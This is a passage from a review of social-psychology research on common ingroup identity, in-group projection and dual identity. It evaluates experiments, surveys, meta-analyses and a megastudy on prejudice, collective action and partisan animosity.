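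Gaertner and Dovidio can object, as they could to Hornsey and Hogg's experiments, that this was not a full merger. If the six had come to see themselves as one group, the students in charge might have shared equally. But a government can easily tell citizens how much they have in common without changing its budget.

Saguy and colleagues then surveyed Arab citizens of Israel, a disadvantaged minority, about their Jewish friends. Those with more Jewish friends saw Jews as fairer toward Arabs, and those who saw Jews as fairer supported social change less. Dovidio presents a similar model for Muslims in India, where the outcome is willingness to take collective action.

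The survey evidence is weaker than the laboratory evidence. No coefficient in either model is larger than 0.39, and several steps separate contact from support for change. Three links of 0.39 would multiply to only 0.06, so any single path from friendship to lower support must have a small effect. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because Arabs who care less about political change may find it easier to make Jewish friends. Some may also have Jewish friends who really are fair, which would make their more favorable view of Jews at least partly accurate. The researchers could compare expectations with the other side's actual behavior in the experiment, but not in the survey.

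*Let Them Eat Harmony* likewise argues that encouraging disadvantaged people to like the advantaged may lead them to underestimate injustice and lose interest in challenging it. Ufkes, Calcagno and colleagues looked for the reasons in two experiments, reported in *Understanding how common ingroup identity undermines collective action among disadvantaged-group members*. In *Included but invisible*, the model's founders, Dovidio and Gaertner, and their colleagues add that people may deliberately stress what groups share to hold back change. This gives minorities a good reason to ask who is proposing the shared identity.

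In a comparison by Wright and Lubensky that Dovidio summarizes, prejudice falls when people identify weakly with their own group, think they could move between groups, notice little inequality and see the other group in a good light. People take collective action under nearly the opposite conditions, when they identify strongly with their group, think they can't leave it, notice the inequality and see the other group in a bad light.

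Still, less collective action may be better if a minority has little to complain about or if protest would end in violence. The finding is most troubling where the inequality is serious and the stronger group won't fix it unprompted. For such cases, Saguy and colleagues recommend conversations that cover both what the groups share and what is unfair between them, an approach that resembles a dual identity. Their experiment didn't test this, so the recommendation remains a reasonable guess.

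### Whether the stronger group supports change

If a shared identity led the stronger group to support equality, the weaker group might not need to apply so much pressure. But people often accept equality in principle and oppose the policies meant to bring it about. *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality*, a telephone survey of 1,917 Black and White South Africans, examined whether contact narrows this gap and found continuing resistance among Whites.

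A shared identity may make unfair treatment harder to see. In experiments that Banfield and Dovidio published in 2013, White Americans who had a common American identity in mind were less likely to recognize discrimination against Black people when it was subtle. Those with a dual identity in mind did better and were more willing to act against discrimination. This makes sense, because someone thinking only about Americans has no particular reason to notice that a rejected job applicant is Black.

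The samples in that work were fairly small and came from a single country. In *Support for Social Change Among Members of Advantaged Groups*, Frisch, Sebben and colleagues (2022) looked for the same advantage of dual identity in a much larger survey. They analyzed answers from 2,304 people in 12 countries who belonged to advantaged ethnic or religious groups, such as White Brazilians, non-Muslim Germans and Swiss nationals. About two-thirds were women, and the median age was 24.

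Respondents rated how far they saw their own group and a disadvantaged one as one common group, two separate groups, two separate groups within one common group, or unique individuals. They also reported how often they had supported equality for the disadvantaged group, for example by signing petitions, attending workshops or voting for sympathetic candidates. Asking about past actions was a good choice because people promise more than they do. For each of the six activities, most respondents had never done it. 86 percent had never attended a demonstration, and 55 percent had never voted for such a candidate.

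Frisch and colleagues also asked about "accepting contact", meaning whether respondents felt welcome among members of the disadvantaged group and not judged as prejudiced or immoral. The idea is that people in privileged groups worry about their moral reputation and become more willing to help once they feel accepted. The table shows how each answer correlated with support for change.

| | Past support | Intended support |
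|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Dual identity | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Two separate groups | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Separate individuals | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Accepting contact | 0.20 | 0.34 |

Dual identity has no advantage over the one-group view in these figures, and gains one only after statistical adjustment. When Frisch and colleagues analyzed all four views together with the quality of contact, dual identity still predicted past support, with a standardized coefficient of 0.08. The one-group view no longer predicted past support, but it still predicted what people intended to do.

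The adjustment may partly explain this difference. The one-group view was more strongly associated with accepting contact (0.27) than dual identity was (0.15), so holding contact constant weakens its link to action more. This removes part of a real effect if good contact leads people to act by making them feel like one group, but the adjustment is right if contact produces the feeling and the action separately. A cross-sectional survey can't tell which is true, so it gives only modest support to dual identity as the better view for the stronger group to hold.

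In any case, the link is small. With a correlation of 0.10, dual identity accounts for about 1 percent of the differences in past support, compared with 4 percent for accepting contact. Frisch and colleagues conclude that programs for advantaged groups should concentrate on creating accepting contact, and that changing how people picture the groups may matter less. They had also predicted that accepting contact would help most among people with a dual identity, but it was linked to support about equally however people pictured the groups, and the sample was large enough to detect even a very small difference.

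Frisch and colleagues point out that cause and effect could be reversed here too. Someone who goes to a demonstration for immigrants' rights will probably meet immigrants who are glad to see them, and may then start to think of the two groups as different parts of one country.

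## The in-group projection critique: whose traits define the shared group

Two people who both call themselves American may picture a typical American differently. In 1999 the psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel built the in-group projection model on this possibility. They argued that people tend to see a superordinate group in the image of their own subgroup, so the other subgroup looks like a poor example of it. A shared identity can then give people a new reason to look down on the out-group.

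### From a shared standard to a deviant out-group

Mummendey and Wenzel started from self-categorization theory, as Gaertner and Dovidio had. Turner had argued that a shared category makes people feel alike, but also that it gives them a standard for ranking one another. Gaertner and Dovidio relied on the feeling of likeness, while Mummendey and Wenzel applied the ranking to whole groups. Wenzel, Mummendey and Waldzus (2007), in *Superordinate identities and intergroup conflict*, illustrate the argument with natural and social scientists. It runs roughly as follows:

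1. People can compare two groups only as parts of some larger category. Natural and social scientists are comparable because both are scientists, just as apples and oranges are comparable as fruit.
2. They compare the groups on the traits that define the larger category, such as being rigorous.
3. The prototype of the larger category serves as the standard. People usually value the categories they belong to, so they think better of a subgroup the closer it comes to the prototype.
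4. What counts as a prototypical scientist is partly a matter of opinion, and people want their own group to do well. A natural scientist may therefore decide that real scientists run experiments. This step is in-group projection.
5. Social scientists who don't run experiments now seem deficient as scientists, when before they only seemed different.

Waldzus (2009) points out in *The ingroup projection model* that musicians don't run experiments either, but natural scientists don't hold this against them. People apply a larger category's standards only to the groups inside it. The theory challenges recategorization because bringing an out-group into a larger "us" also exposes it to the standards of that "us". Wenzel and colleagues describe the resulting thought as "we should be the same - namely like us".

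If both groups project, they will often disagree about which of them better represents the shared group. Mummendey and Wenzel made this disagreement part of their definition of social discrimination, which is unequal treatment that one group considers justified but the other group, or an outside observer, does not. The definition helps explain how people can discriminate without thinking they are doing wrong. It works less well when a badly treated group has come to accept its lower status, because then only an outsider can call the treatment discrimination.

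### Measuring who is typical

Relative prototypicality is the degree to which people see their own subgroup as more typical of the superordinate group than the other subgroup is. Steffens, Reese and colleagues asked about this directly in *When does activating diversity alleviate, when does it increase intergroup bias?* (2017). They asked high school girls how much they agreed that heterosexual girls are "typical girls" and how much they agreed that lesbian girls are, then took the difference between the two ratings.

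Direct questions can give away the purpose of a study, so researchers often ask about traits instead. In one version, participants name four traits that set each subgroup apart, then rate how well all eight describe the superordinate group. In another, they rate both subgroups and the superordinate group on the same list of traits. The researcher then calculates how far each subgroup's profile is from that of the superordinate group:

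distance = √[(difference on trait 1)² + (difference on trait 2)² + …]

relative prototypicality = distance of the out-group − distance of the in-group

In this invented example, a psychology student and a business student rate their two groups and students in general on three traits, each from 1 to 7. They agree completely about the two groups but rate students in general differently.

| | Critical | Sociable | Ambitious |
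|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology students | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Business students | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Students in general, to the psychology student | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Students in general, to the business student | 4 | 5 | 6 |

For the psychology student, her group differs from students in general by 0, 1 and −1, a distance of √2, or 1.41. Business students differ by −3, 0 and 3, a distance of √18, or 4.24. The relative prototypicality of her group is therefore 4.24 − 1.41 = 2.83. For the business student, the distances are 1.41 for his group and 3.74 for psychology students, so his group has a relative prototypicality of 2.33. Each thinks their own group is more typical, although neither holds a mistaken stereotype of the other.

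The direct and trait-based measures agree only loosely. Wenzel and colleagues report correlations of 0.39 and 0.35 between them in two studies, so each measure accounts for less than a sixth of the variation in the other. The scores also can't show where the overlap came from. A German who thinks both Germans and Europeans are hardworking may have applied a view of Germans to Europeans, or an ideal of Europe to Germans. Wenzel and colleagues use the word "projection" for both.

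### Two groups, two prototypes

The first prediction is that two groups will disagree about which of them is more typical of the group they share. In the first study of *The Ingroup as Pars Pro Toto*, Wenzel, Mummendey and colleagues (2003) asked 108 business students and 51 psychology students to rate the two groups, and students in general, on 24 attributes. Each group saw itself as closer to students in general than the other group saw it. *Of Bikers, Teachers and Germans* (Waldzus, Mummendey and colleagues, 2004) reports the same kind of disagreement between riders of sport bikes and choppers, and between primary school and high school teachers.

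The disagreement also extends to what members of the shared group look like. Wenzel, Waldzus and Steffens (2016), in *Ingroup Projection as a Challenge of Diversity*, describe an experiment by Imhoff and colleagues in which Portuguese and German participants repeatedly chose which of two computer-generated faces looked more European. The researchers averaged the chosen faces for each country. New judges from both countries thought the average from the Portuguese choices looked more Portuguese and the average from the German choices looked more German.

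These comparisons don't show whether people adjust their picture of the larger group to suit their own group. *When "different" means "worse"* (Waldzus, Mummendey and Wenzel, 2005) tested this in an experiment with 213 participants, in which Germans compared themselves with either Italians or the British. Germans seemed more orderly and punctual next to Italians, and more easygoing and companionable next to the British. The participants' picture of Europeans shifted in the same direction. Thinking about Italians made Europeans seem less Italian, although the opposite might have been expected. This is good causal evidence for projection, because the researchers changed the comparison and the picture of Europeans changed as a result.

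*Exemplar-based ingroup projection* (2024) tested projection with political leaders instead of traits in three preregistered experiments, two in Israel with 145 and 103 participants and one in the United States with 381. Israelis associated the nation more with leaders of their own political camp than with those of the rival camp. They were also more likely to falsely remember that their own side's leaders had appeared with the national category. In the American experiment, Democrats and Republicans both associated American symbols more readily with their own side's leaders. An appeal to shared American identity, like Levendusky's, may therefore bring different people to mind for each party. Levendusky still found that his appeal increased liking, so projection doesn't always cancel the benefit.

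Wanting one's own group to look good may not be the only cause of in-group projection. Machunsky and Meiser (2014), in *Cognitive Components of Ingroup Projection*, showed that people consider a group more typical when they picture it as a general type than when they picture individual examples, even when they belong to neither group. People may therefore use their own group as a guide to the larger one simply because they have a clear idea of their own. In the third experiment, though, membership made a further difference. Rosa and Waldzus found that each explanation can hold in different circumstances. When a group's high status was secure, its members projected more if they had to answer quickly, which suggests a mental shortcut. When its status was insecure, they projected more if they had time to think, which looks more like self-defense.

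### People attached to both groups

Mummendey and Wenzel expected projection to be strongest in people who identify with both their own subgroup and the superordinate group. These people care about the shared standard and also want their subgroup to meet it. Their prediction conflicts with Gaertner and Dovidio's case for dual identity.

Wenzel and colleagues found the predicted pattern in both correlational studies in *The Ingroup as Pars Pro Toto*. In the first, they divided business and psychology students into four sets by whether they identified strongly or weakly with their field and with students in general. Those who identified strongly with both saw their field as more typical of students than the other three sets did. In the second, 91 Germans compared themselves with Poles, and those who felt strongly both German and European projected most. Waldzus cites a survey by Strotmann of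 more than 1,500 people in five regions of Spain, where the result was the same for people attached to both their region and the country.

None of this shows that attachment causes projection, because people who already think their group represents Europe may find it easier to feel European. Waldzus, Mummendey and Rosendahl therefore tried to change people's attachment. They told 40 biology undergraduates that a computer would calculate how strongly they identified with biologists and with natural scientists from their skin's electrical resistance, measured by a device on one hand. The results were made up. Students who were told that they identified strongly with both groups rated biologists as more typical natural scientists than the other students did.

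The experiment supports the claim that dual identification leads to projection, but not the claim that projection leads to bias. A table by Wenzel and colleagues gives a correlation of 0.12 between projection and attitudes toward the other group in this experiment, so students who projected more were slightly friendlier, if anything. With only 40 students, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.20 to 0.42.

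### Does projection lead to bias?

Wenzel and colleagues pooled 29 samples with a total of 1,842 people and found an average correlation of −0.22 between relative prototypicality and a good opinion of the out-group. The correlation was negative in 26 of the samples, but relative prototypicality accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in those opinions. The pool included unpublished results, which makes it less likely that only successful studies were counted. However, it covers a narrow range of groups, since 19 of the 29 samples consisted of Germans judging Poles, Italians or the British.

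When relative prototypicality is split into its two parts, seeing the out-group as typical went with a better opinion of it (0.23), but seeing one's own group as typical was almost unrelated to that opinion (−0.05). The second result fits somewhat poorly with a theory that people treat their own group as the standard. Wenzel and colleagues reply that they asked only for opinions of the out-group, so its typicality would naturally matter more. A skeptic could answer that people who like Poles are more willing to call them good Europeans, in which case the opinion comes first.

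Two kinds of experiment bear on this objection. In the third study of *The Ingroup as Pars Pro Toto*, 60 Germans wrote about either the good or the bad aspects of Europe. Among those who wrote about the good aspects, participants who saw Germans as more typical of Europeans thought somewhat worse of Poles (standardized coefficient −0.22, not statistically reliable). Among those who wrote about the bad aspects, participants who saw Germans as more typical thought better of Poles (0.44). Mummendey and Wenzel had predicted this reversal, because being typical of something bad does not reflect well on a group. But the skeptic would also predict it, since someone who likes Poles will want to keep them apart from a Europe seen as bad.

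The other experiment is harder for the skeptic to explain. Waldzus and Mummendey asked Germans about Poles after prompting them to think of either Europeans or West Europeans, a category that excludes Poles. Rating Germans as closer to the category than Poles were was correlated with a worse opinion of Poles only when the category was Europeans (r = −0.46). If liking alone produced the ratings, people who liked Poles should also have rated them as similar to West Europeans. A second experiment found a similar result for single mothers judging single fathers. But the key correlations came from only 20 Germans and 30 mothers.

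Waldzus and Mummendey also tried to change relative prototypicality directly. They had some Germans write arguments that Germans and the British were both typical Europeans, and others write that Germans were more typical. Among the 48 people analyzed, those who argued that Germans were more typical showed more bias. This is the most direct causal evidence in the 2007 review, but arguing that the British are poor examples of Europeans is already close to criticizing them. Kessler and colleagues later questioned native Germans about immigrants on two occasions. They found signs that projection leads to worse attitudes and that worse attitudes lead to projection, so some people may dislike a group first and then decide that it doesn't fit in.

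The link also depends on how people picture their own group. *On the Crucial Role of Mental Ingroup Representation for Ingroup Bias* reports two experiments in which relative prototypicality was strongly related to bias when participants mentally set aside in-group members who didn't fit the group's image, but not reliably related to it when they didn't.

Even humanity can serve as the larger group. Wenzel and colleagues describe work by Reese and colleagues in which people in a rich country judged rich countries more typical of humankind than poor ones. Those who saw a greater difference in typicality also considered global inequality more legitimate, and a later study found a similar pattern in actual donations.

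### Describing the larger group as diverse

If projection requires a clear prototype, one remedy is to make the prototype vague. In 2003, Waldzus and colleagues had 63 Germans rate Europeans on nine attributes, then showed them invented results from earlier surveys. Some participants saw that other Germans agreed with them about Europeans, and others saw that nobody agreed. Projection was lower when nobody seemed to agree. But people who identified with both Germany and Europe projected just as much in that case, perhaps because a vague prototype leaves more room for people who are determined to project.

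Their other remedy, getting people to think of the shared group as diverse, worked better. They asked 88 Germans to imagine explaining either the unity or the diversity of Europe to someone. Participants who wrote about unity thought Germans were more typical Europeans than Poles, while those who wrote about diversity thought the two were about equally typical. This difference appeared even among people who identified strongly with both Germany and Europe. Waldzus compares a diverse category to birds, of which robins and eagles are both good examples.

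These experiments show that how the larger group is described affects projection, but the effect on bias is less certain. Participants' opinions of Poles did not improve overall in either of the 2003 experiments. The researchers found only an indirect effect, through lower projection, and that estimate has the usual weakness of mediation analysis. In Waldzus and colleagues' 2005 experiment, thinking about diversity did improve opinions of the British and Italians overall.

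Asking participants to write about diversity may also suggest to them that they ought to approve of it. An experiment by Meireles avoided this problem by encouraging business administration students to think in terms of several independent dimensions, in a task that never mentioned the groups they would later judge. The students then projected less when comparing themselves with accountancy students. Outside the laboratory, Ehrke and colleagues found that a diversity training program had lasting positive effects on attitudes. Participants came to see the larger group as more varied, which statistically accounted for the improvement.

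In 2017 Steffens and colleagues revised the theory by showing that talk of diversity can backfire with people who think their group represents the whole. In their first experiment, 98 heterosexual men listed groups of men under either "the dynamic male image" or "traditional manhood". Thinking about diversity increased the feeling that others were threatening the male image among men who considered heterosexual men far more typical than gay men, but reduced it among those who saw a smaller difference.

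The second experiment measured attitudes more carefully in 77 high school students. Participants who saw heterosexual students as much more typical of their gender viewed lesbian or gay peers about 0.9 points more negatively on a seven-point scale after thinking about diversity than after thinking about what is typical. Those who saw less difference viewed these peers about 0.7 points more positively after thinking about diversity, but this could have been chance.

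In the third experiment, Steffens and colleagues changed how typical the participants' group seemed. They asked 171 Americans to think about their country's place either in North America, where most considered Americans typical, or in the world, where most did not. Thinking about diversity then increased threat only in the North American context. This is useful causal evidence, but the study measured threat by agreement that the United States should have "the most important voice in international politics", which sounds more like a wish for power than a feeling of danger. The difference was also barely statistically significant.

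These results create a practical problem, since dominant groups are the usual audience for programs against prejudice and also the most likely to resent them. One possible answer is to start by changing how the dominant group sees itself. Wenzel and colleagues report that Ehrke and Steffens first led Germans without an immigrant background to feel that they were not typical Germans in every respect. Thinking about diversity then reduced their bias. Another answer, from Verkuyten and colleagues, is to consider how indispensable each group is rather than how typical. A small minority can't be typical of a nation, but people can still think the nation would be incomplete without it. In studies in Mauritius, Malaysia and the Netherlands, people who saw other groups as indispensable also had better attitudes toward them or supported immigrants' rights more.

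Diversity can also weaken people's identification with the larger group. Peker and colleagues found that people identified less with a larger group when the researchers described it as having more attributes and subgroups. Gaertner and Dovidio would consider this a serious problem, because their remedy depends on people caring about the larger group.

### When a group accepts that the other is more typical

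Projection has limits, because some claims to be typical would sound absurd. After German reunification, East and West Germans agreed that West Germans were the more typical Germans. The West was larger and richer, and its political system had replaced the East's. The two sides disagreed only about the size of the difference, which East Germans thought was smaller.

Such agreement can make inequality seem fair. Wenzel and colleagues describe a study of 63 university business students, who thought their group had higher status than business students at technical colleges. The more typical they considered their group, the more they thought it deserved its status (a correlation of 0.30). In a laboratory experiment with artificial groups, low-status members who saw their group as more typical thought the status difference was less legitimate. Projection can therefore be a way for the lower-status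 group to challenge its position, and a program that discouraged it in both groups could help preserve the inequality.

The association between "American" and "white" is the best-known case of one subgroup standing for the whole. *American = White?* (Devos and Banaji, 2005) reported six studies of White, Black and Asian Americans. In one, 135 students rated how American each group was. According to *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, the students rated White Americans highest, Black Americans second and Asian Americans last, although they had been told to think of citizens born and living in the United States. On implicit tests, participants also associated "American" more closely with White people than with the other two groups. The association was stronger among White participants with a stronger national identity, as Mummendey and Wenzel would expect.

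The minority participants are more informative, because simple projection would lead each group to link itself most strongly with "American." Kinzler (2025) explains in *The psychological link between whiteness and "Americanness" begins in childhood* that Black participants linked Black and White faces with "American" about equally, but linked Asian faces with it less. Asian American participants linked White faces with "American" more than Asian faces, apparently because they had absorbed a standard that excluded them.

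Kinzler also describes a 2017 study in which children guessed whether people were American or Korean. Most monolingual 5- and 6-year-olds relied on the language they heard, but by about age 9 the children considered White English speakers the most American. This effect was stronger among the older children in South Korea, who can't have been projecting their own group onto Americans. People must therefore learn at least part of the association from the culture around them.

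If people learn the association, it should be able to change. Morehouse, Charlesworth and Banaji (2024), in *Who Is American?*, analyzed data from 579,628 respondents and found that between 2007 and 2022 the association weakened by 54 percent on explicit measures and 47 percent on implicit ones. Morehouse, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Who is American?*, extended the analysis to 666,623 respondents and to 2023. The association also varies by country. Sibley and Barlow found that Australians of European descent linked "Australian" more with themselves than with Indigenous Australians, while New Zealanders of European descent linked "New Zealander" equally with themselves and Māori. New Zealand's official recognition of Māori language and culture may explain this, but the two countries differ in many other ways.

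The association may have political consequences. *Cognitive underpinnings and ecological correlates of implicit bias* (2025) reports that stronger implicit associations of "White" with "American" and "Asian" with "foreign" predicted anti-immigrant voting on 18 ballot initiatives across US counties. County averages can't show that the people with the strongest associations cast those votes.

### Where the two theories disagree

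Gaertner and Dovidio can accept most of this evidence. They never claimed that every way of picturing a common group is fair, and people can see another subgroup as similar to themselves while still ranking it below their own. Projection would then reduce the benefit of a shared identity without necessarily outweighing it. They can also point out that projection requires people to notice the subgroups, since people who see only one group would not ask which part of it is more typical.

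The theories conflict mainly over dual identity and groups that have little to do with each other. The table lists each theory's predictions.

| How people see the groups | Gaertner and Dovidio | Mummendey and Wenzel |
|---|---|---|
| One group, with the subgroups out of mind | Less bias | Nothing to project |
| Dual identity, with a single prototype for the larger group | Less bias | More bias |
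| Dual identity, with a larger group known for its variety | Less bias | Less bias |
| Two groups with no larger group in common | Bias continues | The out-group's differences matter little |

The second row is the best one to test. Wenzel and colleagues suggest that dual identity does harm mainly when the superordinate group fully contains the subgroups. Meiser, Mummendey and Waldzus found that chemistry students projected when they compared themselves with biology students and the common group was "students of the natural sciences", which includes everyone in both groups. They did not reliably project when the common group was "students of the University of Jena", since most chemistry and biology students study elsewhere. But the experiment measured projection, so it leaves open whether bias would follow.

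This distinction offers another explanation for the conflicting surveys of the high school and the merged banks. A merged bank wholly contains the two old ones, whereas an ethnic group extends far beyond any school. The wording of the questions may also have mattered. A team needs players with different strengths, so high school students who agreed that they were "different groups playing on the same team" may have been describing a group whose members are expected to differ. Shi and colleagues' study of urban residents and rural migrants is harder to explain this way. Both groups are within China, yet a reminder of their dual identity reduced prejudice or left it about the same. Supporters of the in-group projection model could answer that the article used in the study mentioned the two groups' different traditions, and so presented China as diverse. To settle this, researchers would have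 to say in advance whether a larger group has a single prototype, and then measure both projection and bias.

Experiments by Gómez and colleagues, who included Gaertner and Dovidio, suggest that it also matters who proposes the shared identity. Spaniards became friendlier toward Eastern European immigrants when they learned that other Spaniards saw both groups as Europeans, but less friendly when they learned that the immigrants did. A sense that the two groups' values were incompatible statistically accounted for the drop. Wenzel and colleagues think the Spaniards may have suspected the immigrants of projection and heard "we are all Europeans" as a claim that Europe should become more like Eastern Europe.

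## Pooled estimates, large comparisons and replications

Many of the experiments on shared identity involved fewer than 200 people, and several contradict one another. Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of recategorization itself, though one would help. *The Psychological Effects and Influencing Factors Of Common Ingroup Identity* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research without pooling it. It lists benefits such as less prejudice and more helping, but also cases where a common identity reduced trust or increased hostility. It also notes that the benefits can be short-lived when the original groups matter as much to people as race or religion do.

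The closest meta-analyses cover related beliefs, memory for who belongs with whom, and contact between groups. One very large experiment tested common-identity messages directly.

### Beliefs about group differences

Leslie, Bono and colleagues, in *On Melting Pots and Salad Bowls* (2020), pooled 296 effects from 167 samples. They looked at what people believe a society or workplace should do about differences such as ethnicity and gender, and whether those beliefs go with less bias. They distinguished four beliefs:

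- Colorblindness is the belief that people should ignore group differences, or pay attention to what groups have in common or what makes each person unique.
- Meritocracy is the belief in treating groups equitably.
- Assimilation is the belief that minorities should give up their own practices and adopt those of the dominant group.
- Multiculturalism is the belief that people should learn about, preserve or value group differences.

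The table gives the average correlations. Those in parentheses could be chance.

| | Prejudice | Discrimination | Stereotyping | Support for diversity policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorblindness | −0.07 | (−0.08) | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| Meritocracy | (−0.15) | −0.48 | (0.00) | −0.45 |
| Assimilation | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.17 | −0.38 |
| Multiculturalism | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 | 0.57 |

These figures are somewhat larger than the correlations in the original studies, because Leslie and colleagues corrected for the unreliability of questionnaires:

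corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the belief measure × reliability of the outcome measure)

Multiculturalism and prejudice correlated at −0.26, or −0.32 after correction. Multiculturalism accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in prejudice even after correction, and colorblindness accounts for less than 1 percent.

Multiculturalism corresponds only loosely to dual identity, and colorblindness only loosely to the one-group representation, so the table does not establish that dual identity works better. Colorblindness includes a focus on unique individuals, which is decategorization. In Dovidio and Kafati's survey, assimilation corresponded to the one-group representation, and in the table assimilation is associated with more prejudice. A belief that minorities should behave like the majority is also close to in-group projection. The pooled link between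 assimilation and prejudice was 0.38 in samples made up entirely of dominant-group members, but a statistically unreliable 0.07 in samples of minorities. We would expect this difference from Mummendey and Wenzel's critique.

Multiculturalism matches only the half of dual identity in which groups stay distinct, because someone can want each group to keep its customs without feeling that the groups belong together. The result therefore supports Hewstone and Brown's proposal about as well as Gaertner and Dovidio's. Meritocracy has no counterpart in the model, because people can insist on equal treatment however many groups they see.

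The direction of cause is also uncertain, since 77 percent of the studies were correlational and people who already like immigrants will probably find multiculturalism attractive. For many of the pairings, Leslie and colleagues had too few experiments to check whether the experimental results were weaker. They also estimated that 80 percent of the true correlations between multiculturalism and prejudice lie between −0.62 and −0.02, so the belief may make a large difference in some settings and almost none in others.

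### Who said what

The first change that the model predicts is in how people sort one another, and psychologists can measure this without asking about groups. In the "who said what?" task, participants see photographs of people, each paired with a sentence that the person supposedly said. After a distraction, they try to match the sentences to the speakers. Their mistakes show how they sorted the speakers. Someone who sorts by race will confuse one Black speaker with another more often than with a White speaker:

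sorting by race = same-race errors − different-race errors

Researchers first have to correct for chance. With four Black and four White speakers, a participant who picks the wrong speaker could have picked any of three who are the same race as the correct speaker or four who are not, so random guessing produces more different-race errors.

In 2001 Robert Kurzban and his colleagues gave the task to 107 students, using an argument between two basketball teams that each had Black and White players. The sentences contained clues to each player's team. For some students, all the players wore the same color shirt, and for others, each team had its own color. Students sorted the players less by race when the shirts showed the teams, which Kurzban and his colleagues called "erasing race". In versions with both men and women, students still sorted strongly by sex. The researchers concluded that people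 notice race largely as a clue to who is on whose side, so a better clue can partly replace it.

*A Meta-Analysis of the “Erasing Race” Effect in the United States* (Woodley of Menie, Heeney and colleagues, 2020) combined nine estimates from five American studies with 1,432 participants. The average correlation between visible team membership and reduced sorting by race was 0.137, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation, so "erasing" is too strong a word. All nine estimates were in the same direction, although seven were not statistically significant individually. The largest sample, with 463 participants, came from the only preregistered study, meaning one whose researchers had announced their method and prediction beforehand. It showed a correlation of 0.09.

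Two corrections make the effect smaller. When Woodley of Menie and colleagues allowed for results that might have gone unpublished, the estimate fell to about 0.11. Researchers had meanwhile found a better way to correct for chance errors, and applying that correction alone reduced the estimate to about 0.07. Both figures are still statistically reliable. But the two problems could easily exist together, and subtracting both corrections would leave about 0.04, which could be due to chance.

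Even so, the experiments are useful because participants can't easily fake their memory errors to please a researcher. The effect also doesn't seem to require a rivalry. It was, if anything, larger in a study where the speakers volunteered for two charities that were not competing. The main limitation is that the experiments don't measure how much participants like people or how they treat them. A student who confuses a Black player with a White teammate has grouped them together, but may not feel any warmer toward either.

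### Twenty-five treatments for partisan hostility

The best evidence on feelings comes from a megastudy, a single experiment that compares many treatments with the same control group. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu, 2024) tested short online treatments on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. The research team selected the 25 treatments from 252 ideas submitted by academics and activists.

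The team scored partisan animosity from 0 to 100 by averaging how coldly participants felt toward the other party and how little they gave a stranger from that party when dividing 50 cents. The control group averaged 68.1.

Two of the treatments were texts about a common identity. In one, participants read that news media create division to attract an audience and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that rejects this division. In the other, they read that both sides share an American identity, which includes supporting democracy and rejecting violence.

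| Change compared with the control group | Exhausted majority | American identity |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity, same session | −10.22 | −9.20 |
| Partisan animosity, two weeks later | −4.48 | −3.95 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Rose | Fell slightly |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Fell | Fell |
| Support for partisan violence | No reliable change | No reliable change |

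Of the 25 treatments that Voelkel and colleagues tested, the two that emphasized an identity shared across parties had the second and third largest immediate effects, at about half a standard deviation each. On average, the treatments reduced animosity by 5.0 points, which Voelkel and colleagues equate to about eight years of its recent growth in the United States. These results make Levendusky's experiments on American identity more credible, even though other researchers could not reproduce his July 4 finding. Jeboda and colleagues' chatbot had much weaker effects with a similar message about immigrants, perhaps because Democrats and Republicans already accept that the other side is American.

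Another treatment, which showed participants how much the two parties agree on policy, reduced animosity by only 3.43 points, so the common-identity texts probably did more than point out similarities. A video about shared economic interests, which presented the superrich as a common enemy, reduced it by less than 2 points. Common interests and a common enemy are therefore not enough by themselves, at least in a short video. A shared identity isn't essential either, since the most effective treatment, a video of British people who disagreed about politics and got along anyway, reduced animosity by 10.47 points.

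The texts also contained more than a common label. The text about the exhausted majority blamed the media for the conflict, which gives readers a reason to forgive the other party even if they feel no bond with it.

### Beyond feelings

People in the control group gave the stranger an average of 17.6 cents, and the 25 treatments increased this by an average of 2.2 cents. Treatments that improved feelings more also tended to increase giving more (a correlation of 0.83), so the common-identity texts probably increased it too. Because the stranger could not return the favor, the increase fits the identity account better than the reciprocity account. But participants risked at most 50 cents. They also decided soon after reading a message in favor of getting along, so some may have given more because the researchers seemed to want it.

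The political results are less consistent. Both texts made people less willing to vote for candidates of their own party who had violated democratic principles. The American-identity text also reduced denial of recent presidential election results. But the exhausted-majority text increased support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. People who read the American-identity text also read that Americans support democracy, so its better result may come from that claim rather than from a feeling of belonging to a shared group.

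Across all 25 treatments, the effect on animosity was only weakly related to the effect on support for undemocratic practices (0.25) and unrelated to the effect on support for partisan violence (−0.02). A program can therefore make rival groups like each other more without reducing their support for undemocratic practices or violence.

The figures for two weeks later come from an earlier draft, *Megastudy Identifying Successful Interventions to Strengthen Americans’ Democratic Attitudes* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and colleagues, 2022). A little over 40 percent of each text's initial effect remained. Only about half of the people invited back took part, so the researchers weighted the answers. A second analysis, which added people who had never finished the first survey, put the remaining effects at 3.03 and 3.19 points. On either estimate, a few minutes of reading still had a detectable effect after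 two weeks, which most laboratory experiments on the model could not have shown. The exhausted-majority text's harmful effect on support for undemocratic practices was no longer reliable by then.

### Small samples, short follow-ups and missing failures

Few studies of prejudice are nearly this large. *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?*, the notes to a podcast, summarizes a 2021 review by Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Roni Porat and colleagues of 418 experiments on reducing prejudice. Most tested brief, small-scale treatments. Paluck and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when successful experiments are more likely to be published than failed ones.

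Publication bias distorts findings most when samples are small. Suppose a treatment improves attitudes by 0.2 standard deviations, and a researcher tests it on two groups of 25 people. The difference between the groups has to reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the experiment will succeed only if it overestimates the effect almost threefold. If journals publish only the successes, readers will see an effect that looks large and consistent. This is a reason for caution about several experiments on shared identity and in-group projection, including the one with the injured football fan.

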